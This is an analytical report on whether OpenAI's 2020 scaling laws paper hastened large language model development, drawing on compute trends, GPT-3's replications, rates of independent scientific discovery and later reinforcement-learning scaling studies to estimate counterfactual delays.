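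The largest training runs did not keep growing at this pace. The largest run in the 2018 analysis was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run of May 2020 would have used about 550 times as much compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, published that month, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to an estimate by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) report in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*.

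Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable AI systems and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They also identified a separate group of very large models, mostly from big companies, that appeared from late 2015 onwards and doubled in compute about every ten months. They were not confident in this division, which was based on only 16 large models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later analysed language models separately, looking at the ten largest by compute at each point from June 2017 to May 2024. Their compute grew about tenfold a year over the whole period, but growth slowed in about June 2020 to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's explanation is that language models had started far behind systems such as AlphaGo Zero, and their compute grew quickly until they caught up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives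 a rate of fivefold a year since 2020, a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold.

In these figures, growth did not speed up after January 2020. We might expect it to have done so if the scaling laws paper had persuaded companies to spend much more than they otherwise would have. But the figures are only weak evidence against a moderate effect. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the slowdown runs from April 2019 to December 2021, which includes the Microsoft investment, the paper, GPT-3 and most of GPT-3's imitators. The paper could also have kept growth at fivefold a year when it would otherwise have fallen further.

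### GPT-3 as a test of the equations

OpenAI announced GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, four months after the scaling laws paper. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They wanted to know whether a large enough model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

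They gave two reasons to expect that it could. Language models had improved with each increase in size from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, a record that included the models from NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI had its own evidence that loss fell smoothly with scale. OpenAI's scaling laws also guided how they used their compute. The laws favoured larger models and fewer tokens, so they trained a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters using about as much compute as Facebook had used for a model of 355 million.

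Yonatan Bisk and colleagues looked at the same record and doubted that scale would bring further gains. They pointed out in April 2020 that Turing-NLG had twice as many parameters as Megatron-LM but was only 1.5 percentage points more accurate on LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, and concluded that larger hardware and datasets were "not the path forward". The small gain is less discouraging in light of OpenAI's scaling law for model size, by which doubling the parameters should lower the loss by only about 5%, but a further tenfold increase should lower it by another 16%. GPT-3 then raised the LAMBADA score from 68% to 76%, and to 86% with examples in the prompt.

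The GPT-3 paper also contained evidence for the compute law. One of its graphs showed loss falling along the predicted line for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. A reader who had missed the January paper could have learned from this graph that the trend existed and had held up in a demanding test.

In October 2020 Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the measurements to images, video, mathematics problems, and pictures paired with captions. They fitted

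L = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

where x is N or C and L∞ is the irreducible error, which the January equations had left out. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the loss per token approaches 3.12 as the model grows. A billion-parameter model should come within about 0.02 of that limit. For language, even the GPT-3 results gave them no meaningful estimate of the limit.

The best model size grew as roughly C^0.7 for every kind of data, so finding 7 seemed to hold well beyond language. This agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same company was using similar methods, and the exponent for language later turned out to be closer to 0.5. Henighan and colleagues, including Heewoo Jun, who had worked on Baidu's 2017 study, cited that study and Rosenfeld's 2019 paper as earlier evidence that gains from scale are predictable. Their paper provides a lot of evidence about how general the laws are, but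 little about whether anyone outside OpenAI would have found them.

### Gopher and the other copies

DeepMind kept the first large replication, its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, secret for a year. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) described it in *Scaling Language Models* in December 2021, but dated the model to December 2020. They had collected its training data during 2020, including a copy of Wikipedia from October and web pages from November.

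These dates weaken one of Gwern Branwen's arguments in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Branwen noted that nobody had matched GPT-3 by late October 2020, and took this as a sign that DeepMind lacked conviction. DeepMind was evidently preparing to match it then, and finished about seven months after GPT-3's announcement. It already had the chips and the engineers, so seven months is a reasonable guide to how fast a well-equipped laboratory could copy a model it knew worked. Deciding to build such a model without an example would probably have taken longer.

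Other organisations followed in public:

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei, China | April 2021 | Up to 200 billion |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | October 2021 | 530 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind, UK | December 2021 | 280 billion |
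| OPT | Meta, US | May 2022 | 175 billion |

Four of the six models are within 17% of GPT-3's size. Companies that used the scaling equations would have arrived at different sizes, since they had different amounts of compute. Even GPT-3 was much smaller than the 2020 rule recommended for its compute. Most of these companies seem to have copied GPT-3 rather than used the equations. DeepMind even trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, although it had collected well over two trillion.

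The developers' stated motives support the same conclusion, though not all of them distinguish the influence of OpenAI's paper from that of GPT-3. Rae and colleagues credited both when they wrote that GPT-3 had realised "the empirically predicted gains to scale". They also said that power laws had been discovered independently by Kaplan and colleagues and by an earlier team, evidently Baidu's, that had studied recurrent networks. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), the Microsoft and NVIDIA team said they were "compelled by the impressive qualitative performance improvements" that had come with larger models. Both companies were already building such models before OpenAI's paper, so they may have needed the least persuading.

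### Who else was studying scaling?

A group that would have found the equations without OpenAI might be visible in the research of the next two years. Most of the published studies do not help much, because they started from OpenAI's results:

- Zhuohan Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, posted *Train Large, Then Compress* in February 2020, about five weeks after OpenAI's paper. They found that larger Transformers learned so much faster that the most efficient strategy was to train a very large model and stop early. Their experiments must have been largely independent, given the dates.
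- Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT extended his 2019 equation in June 2020 to networks from which most of the connections had been removed. This work continued his own line of research.
- Andy Jones measured in April 2021 how well programs of different sizes played the board game Hex, and how much compute they needed. He drew on Baidu, Rosenfeld and OpenAI.
- Xiaohua Zhai and colleagues at Google studied image Transformers in June 2021, and Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues at Google studied translation that September. Both groups built on Kaplan and colleagues.
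- Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol at Amazon studied speech recognition in 2021, also following OpenAI, although Baidu had measured scaling in speech four years earlier.
- DeepMind's 2022 correction, the Chinchilla paper, set out to answer the allocation question that Kaplan and colleagues had raised.

The Berkeley study is the most important for the counterfactual. It contains finding 6 and the practical advice of finding 7, that most people were training too small a model for too long. It has no equation for how model size should grow with compute, and its models were far smaller than GPT-3. Still, a university group reached OpenAI's most surprising recommendation at almost the same time, as Komatsuzaki had partly done in June 2019.

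We can learn less from the later studies' citations of OpenAI. Researchers have little reason to rediscover a published result, and even someone who would have measured a power law from scratch will naturally cite the existing one. We therefore can't conclude that every group that cited OpenAI's paper needed it. But the speech and translation studies suggest that the paper had become the standard starting point even in fields where Baidu had measured power laws first.

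### The paper, GPT-3 or ChatGPT?

For four months, rivals had the scaling laws paper but not GPT-3. Apart from Turing-NLG, the main large language model from another company in that time was Facebook's BlenderBot, released in April 2020. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) gives its size as 9.4 billion parameters and notes that a smaller version roughly copied the design of Google's Meena. Facebook's paper, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), compares BlenderBot with Meena and argues that scale is not the only thing that matters, which looks like a response to Google. However, even a company completely convinced by the scaling laws paper might have had nothing to announce within four months.

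GPT-3 did not persuade everyone at once either. Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that many researchers at first scoffed at the waste of training a model more than 100 times as large as GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. By Branwen's account, opinion changed over the next six months as people tried the model through OpenAI's paid service. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. They could not have learned this from the equations, which predict loss and not abilities.

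So GPT-3 probably influenced other laboratories more than the paper did. But OpenAI's researchers had used the paper's results to design GPT-3, so it is hard to separate the influence of the two. If OpenAI had kept the equations private and still released GPT-3, rivals could have copied its size and number of tokens, as most of them did anyway. If OpenAI had never measured the scaling laws, it might have built a smaller model, or built one later, and its rivals would have had a less impressive example to follow. These events happened only once, so comparing dates cannot settle how much the paper and GPT-3 each contributed.

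OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, too late to explain any of the models in the tables above. It affected products and budgets instead. Earlier in 2022, Branwen had predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and later called this the essay's most important wrong prediction. Branwen describes ChatGPT as a "Sputnik moment" that led Google to merge Google Brain with DeepMind and have the combined laboratory work on a competitor.

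Sales of AI chips also show the change. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some of the surge was due to NVIDIA's new H100 chip, which would have sold well anyway. But the surge began about three years after the equations were published and two years after DeepMind trained Gopher.

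## Estimates of how long the delay would have been

People who have argued about the delay have mostly considered OpenAI as a whole, not just its scaling laws paper. They asked how much later large language models would have arrived if OpenAI had never scaled anything up, and their answers range from almost no delay to several years. Few showed a calculation. Studies of other sciences give some idea of how often a second team makes the same discovery. There is also a recent case within AI, in which OpenAI showed a trend without giving an equation for it, and others had to find one.

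### Models were growing anyway

In online debates in the summer of 2020, people argued that the delay would have been short because other companies were also building larger models and hardware was getting cheaper. NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft had all built record-sized language models, and they didn't need to believe that scale was the route to human-level AI to do it. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. A large company can justify spending that much just to improve its products. Companies with this motive would have scaled up one step at a time and been at most a few years behind OpenAI.

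Training compute gives a rough check on that figure. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, and the compute behind the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose that each rival had started from a model it had already published and grown at that rate:

| Starting point | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Reaches GPT-3's compute | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Meena, January 2020 | 1,200 | October 2020 | 4 |
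| Google's T5, October 2019 | 380 | March 2021 | 10 |
| Microsoft's Turing-NLG, February 2020 | 190 | December 2021 | 18 |

The fivefold rate is partly due to OpenAI, since many companies were copying GPT-3. At threefold a year, Microsoft would have needed until October 2022 to match GPT-3's compute, nearly two and a half years after GPT-3 came out. The estimate of "a few years at most" therefore still holds, and Google might have needed only a few months. But a company could have matched GPT-3's compute without building a model as good. Google used Meena's compute to train a small model on the same conversations many times, and a bigger version would have impressed fewer people than GPT-3 did.

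The main objection is that companies can leave an obvious improvement unused for years. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two GPUs made for video games. Plenty of organisations could have afforded to try something similar earlier, but hardly any did. On this view, if hardly anyone tried something that cheap, there is little reason to expect anyone to spend millions on a language model. I think the analogy is weaker than it looks, because few people in 2012 had seen a large neural network beat the alternatives. By 2020 they had seen it in speech, images, translation and Go, and three companies were already competing on model size.

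### Was the scaling hypothesis a secret?

Branwen's essay describes OpenAI as betting that it knew "an important truth which is a secret", namely that the scaling hypothesis is true. The evidence was public, but few people believed the hypothesis. After ChatGPT came out, some people went further and argued that the hypothesis had remained a secret in this sense until then, and that anyone who spread the belief was speeding up a dangerous race.

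If they are right, withholding the January paper would have caused little or no delay, because it had been public for almost three years by then and the people who controlled the budgets still didn't believe it. The argument supports a long delay only if we also assume that GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which convinced them, had never been released.

The value of scaling was also known outside OpenAI well before ChatGPT, since more than half a dozen companies had built models at least as large as GPT-3 by May 2022.

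Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most important fact anyone could reveal about the atomic bomb was that it was possible. Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way" to finding it, and that other countries would need "merely a few years". The 50% is a figure of speech, but DeepMind took seven months to get from GPT-3's announcement to Gopher, which fits the general idea. This also suggests that the demonstration, rather than the equations, was the information worth keeping secret.

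Other people object that there was no secret to spread. Informal versions of the scaling hypothesis were indeed familiar well before 2019, at least to anyone who had talked to Ilya Sutskever or read Rich Sutton. But an informal belief that larger models perform better only justifies building a model two or five times as large as the last one. GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, and a company needs either unusual faith or a fitted curve to make an increase that large. The equations may have saved time mainly by letting OpenAI skip the sizes in between.

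### How often a second team makes the same discovery

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, of Columbia University, published a list of 148 discoveries that several people had made independently, according to *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, AcaWiki's summary of their paper. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*. Five men, for example, had claims to the steamboat. Most of the repeat discoveries came within the same decade, Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* reports. A decade is too wide a window to help much in estimating whether scaling laws would have taken one year or three.

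The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples". *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) argues that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. By 2019 the knowledge and tools for scaling laws clearly existed. It is less clear that enough investigators were paying attention, because many people were building large language models but few were measuring how the loss changed with size.

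Lists of multiples can't show how common multiples are, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. To get a rate, we need a field where nearly all projects are recorded, including those that another team published first. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses data from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to a shared database before publication, and the database keeps it hidden until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload structures of the same protein before either can see the other's result, they must have worked independently.

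Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of 67,297 projects. The races tended to be over more important proteins. Papers from the projects in races averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of this research, estimates a somewhat lower rate of 2–3% for academic work. One of its sources is a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, of whom 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, that implies a rate of about 2.5% per project. The review also considers ideas that their discoverers drop. If another team has a 2–3% chance of publishing such an idea each year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54–67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20).

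That is probably too pessimistic even for an average project. Hill and Stein counted only teams that finished within a few months of each other. If papers take four months to come out, a rival must finish no more than four months before or after, an eight-month window. A 5% chance in eight months is about 7.5% a year. At that rate, other teams would replace half of all abandoned projects within about nine years.

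Even nine years is far too long for scaling laws, because they were not an average project. New Things Under the Sun concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from citation records, by looking for several papers that each replaced the same older work in later citations. (Papers that replace the same predecessor may have found related things and not identical ones, so this is a looser test than Hill and Stein's.)

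The record for scaling laws also implies a rate much higher than 7.5% a year. Between December 2017 and February 2020, four groups outside OpenAI (Baidu, Aran Komatsuzaki, Rosenfeld's team and the Berkeley group) independently published part of what OpenAI's January 2020 paper contained. That is about two a year, whereas a rate of 7.5% a year would mean one about every 13 years.

The discovery of the joint equation was a race by Hill and Stein's definition if OpenAI had finished its work before Rosenfeld's paper came out. In structural biology, the team that comes second gets 21% fewer citations, but OpenAI came second and got most of the credit. Part of the reason may be reputation. Hill and Stein found that a famous laboratory that beats a little-known one receives 65% of the two papers' citations, while a little-known laboratory that beats a famous one receives only 46%. OpenAI's experiments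 were also far larger, which is a better reason to cite its paper.

Scientists are poor judges of how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely another team was to beat them between submission and publication. The average answer was 27%, but the true figure was about 3%. OpenAI's secrecy in 2019 is therefore weak evidence that its leaders knew of a close competitor, although OpenAI did have one.

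### Results that nobody picks up

A result can also exist for years without reaching the people who could use it. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart. When they resumed contact, according to New Things Under the Sun, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

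Political barriers explain that delay, but they can't explain the neglect of Baidu's study, which anyone could download in English. Merton describes a closer parallel in the study of multiple discoveries. Observers had been pointing them out for at least a century and a half, and Ogburn and Thomas had published their list 40 years earlier, yet people kept rediscovering the idea and hardly anyone developed it. Merton blamed what he called "motivated neglect", because scientists don't enjoy evidence that someone else would have made their discovery.

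Something similar may have happened to Baidu's results. Researchers whose job was to design architectures had little reason to welcome the finding that a better architecture doesn't make error fall faster as data grows. This is speculation, and there are more ordinary explanations, such as the study's reliance on LSTMs. Branwen suggests another, that Chinese AI companies neglected other areas because they could earn so much from surveillance and online shopping.

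Each pattern fits part of the history. The joint equation was a close race, so removing OpenAI would not have delayed it. The data law was neglected, at least in the two years after Baidu's study, so the next group to measure scaling laws in large language models might have published promptly and still been overlooked for years.

### What happened with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning provides a recent test of how fast outsiders can find an equation once they have seen a trend. In this kind of training, a language model attempts problems, receives a reward for correct answers, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, a model trained this way to reason at length before answering. Two graphs showed accuracy on a mathematics contest rising steadily with the logarithm of compute, one for training compute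 and one for the compute used while answering. OpenAI gave no equation for either trend.

Outsiders had their own curves within about four months, when *T1* (2025) plotted accuracy for a model at several stages of training. Fitted laws took longer. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes an early one from May 2025 that relates a model's reward to how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In June, *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) fitted a power law in training compute, though only for accuracy at predicting the next token. In July, Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the rewards of four small models trained on single GPUs, but they measured training in steps, not compute.

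The September study by Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, comes closer to what OpenAI did in 2020. They trained 63 models with up to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems and fitted

log(error) = −k × log(C) + E

where k and E depend on the size of the model. This is a power law with exponent k. Larger models had a larger k, but the gains shrank above 32 billion parameters. An equation fitted to the smaller models predicted k for the largest one well.

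In October came the first study on a scale to match a company's training runs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and wrote that the field lacked predictive methods like those for ordinary language-model training. They fitted

gain = greatest possible gain / (1 + (M / C)^B)

where M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain and B sets how steeply it improves. From the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, they predicted its performance at 100,000, and the prediction was close.

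| Published | Study | What it related to performance | Months after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | *T1* | Training compute, with no equation | 4 |
| June 2025 | *Reinforcement Pre-Training* | Training compute, for one narrow task | 9 |
| July 2025 | Nimmaturi and colleagues | Training steps | 10 |
| September 2025 | Tan and colleagues | Compute, data and model size | 12 |
| October 2025 | Khatri and colleagues | Compute, tested on a very large run | 13 |

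The gap was therefore nine months for any law in compute and about a year for one that a laboratory could use for planning. Researchers still haven't settled the form of the equation. With B equal to 1, at three times the compute needed for half the possible gain, the S-shaped law gives 75% of that gain and a straight line on a logarithmic axis gives 77%. At ten times that compute, they give 91% and an impossible 108%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the straight line as an approximation away from the ceiling, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both laws fitted its measurements. In 2017, image researchers had the same trouble telling a power law from a logarithm.

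The new laws also took time to become widely known. In early 2026, several months after the October study, Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a living, told Dario Amodei that there was "no publicly known scaling law" for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that other companies had published steady gains on a logarithmic scale and that Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of tasks.

Companies increased their spending without waiting for published equations. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok-3 and Grok-4. Both jumps came before the October study, so the companies can't have based them on outsiders' equations, though they may have had private ones.

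On balance, a year is a reasonable central guess for 2020 as well, provided that outsiders had already seen a model like GPT-3. Outsiders in 2024 had advantages over those in 2020. They knew what a scaling law was, they could download strong models to experiment on, and there were many more of them. Researchers had even fitted scaling laws for reinforcement learning in games. But scaling is harder to measure in reinforcement learning than in ordinary language-model training. Some reinforcement learning methods become unstable in long runs, and changing the method can change the performance ceiling, whereas the loss of an ordinary language model falls smoothly under almost any sensible settings. Even the best model size for a given amount of compute in reinforcement learning was still a research topic in October 2026, when *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026)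 reported a power law for it.

### If only the January paper had been missing

Suppose that OpenAI had withheld the January paper and changed nothing else. The GPT-3 paper would still have come out on 28 May 2020, 126 days later, with its graph of loss against compute. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the formula that went with it:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

This gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3's compute, and the January law gives 1.76. Outsiders would therefore have had finding 3 in a usable form about four months later than they did, along with the sizes and token counts of eight models, which they could have copied.

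Other researchers would have waited longer for finding 7. Its rule for how model size should grow with compute would have appeared about nine months late, in OpenAI's October 2020 paper on images, video and mathematics. Rosenfeld's joint equation for model and dataset size was already public. To delay other researchers much longer, OpenAI would have had to remove the graph from the GPT-3 paper and withhold the October paper.

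### A range for each of the three dates

The ranges below are this report's own estimates, based on the evidence above. The middle column assumes that OpenAI keeps every equation private, along with the graph in the GPT-3 paper, but still builds and releases GPT-3. The right-hand column assumes that nobody at OpenAI ever does the measurements.

| Event | Equations kept private | Measurements never made |
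|---|---|---|
| First publication of the data law and joint equation | No delay | No delay |
| Laws shown to hold for large language models | 1 to 2 years | 1 to 3 years |
| Heavy spending on larger models | 0 to 6 months | 4 months to 2.5 years |

**First publication.** The estimates of zero delay require almost no assumptions, because both equations were in print by September 2019. Without OpenAI's paper, though, a good allocation rule might have appeared anywhere from a year before DeepMind's in March 2022 to two years after it, depending on whether OpenAI's mistaken rule held back the correction or sped it up.

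**Large language models, with the equations private.** This estimate assumes that outsiders in 2020 would have taken about as long as they did with reinforcement learning, which was nine to 13 months. Counting from GPT-3, that gives February to June 2021, or 13 to 17 months after the January paper. The estimated range is wider because fewer people could train large models in 2020, which would have slowed outsiders down, and because members of OpenAI's scaling team left to found Anthropic, which could have spread the results sooner.

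**Large language models, with no measurements.** About two independent scaling studies were appearing each year, and the delay depends mainly on what share of them would have gone on to test models as large as GPT-2. If half had, the average wait would have been one year; if a quarter had, two years; if a tenth had, five. Five years seems too long, because training a model of GPT-2's size got cheaper every year and more groups could afford it.

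**Delay in spending if the equations had stayed private.** The low estimate assumes that companies were copying GPT-3 rather than following the equations. The model sizes they chose support this, as does the growth in spending on reinforcement learning before anyone had published a scaling law for it. The six-month estimate allows for a few executives who would have wanted a forecast or a second successful model before spending the money.

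The range for **spending with no measurements** comes from the compute calculation for Google and Microsoft, which assumes that OpenAI builds nothing like GPT-3. That assumption is probably too strong. OpenAI already had Microsoft's billion dollars, a supercomputer on the way and leaders who believed in scale, so it would probably have trained something large in 2020 or 2021 even without a scaling curve to guide it. So the lower half of the range is more likely.

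A delay in spending would also have shrunk over time, because chips would have kept improving and a field that started late could have increased its compute faster. A field running a year late would have had a fifth of the compute. If its compute had then grown tenfold a year, as it did for language models before mid-2020, while the actual record grew fivefold a year, it would have caught up in a little over two years.
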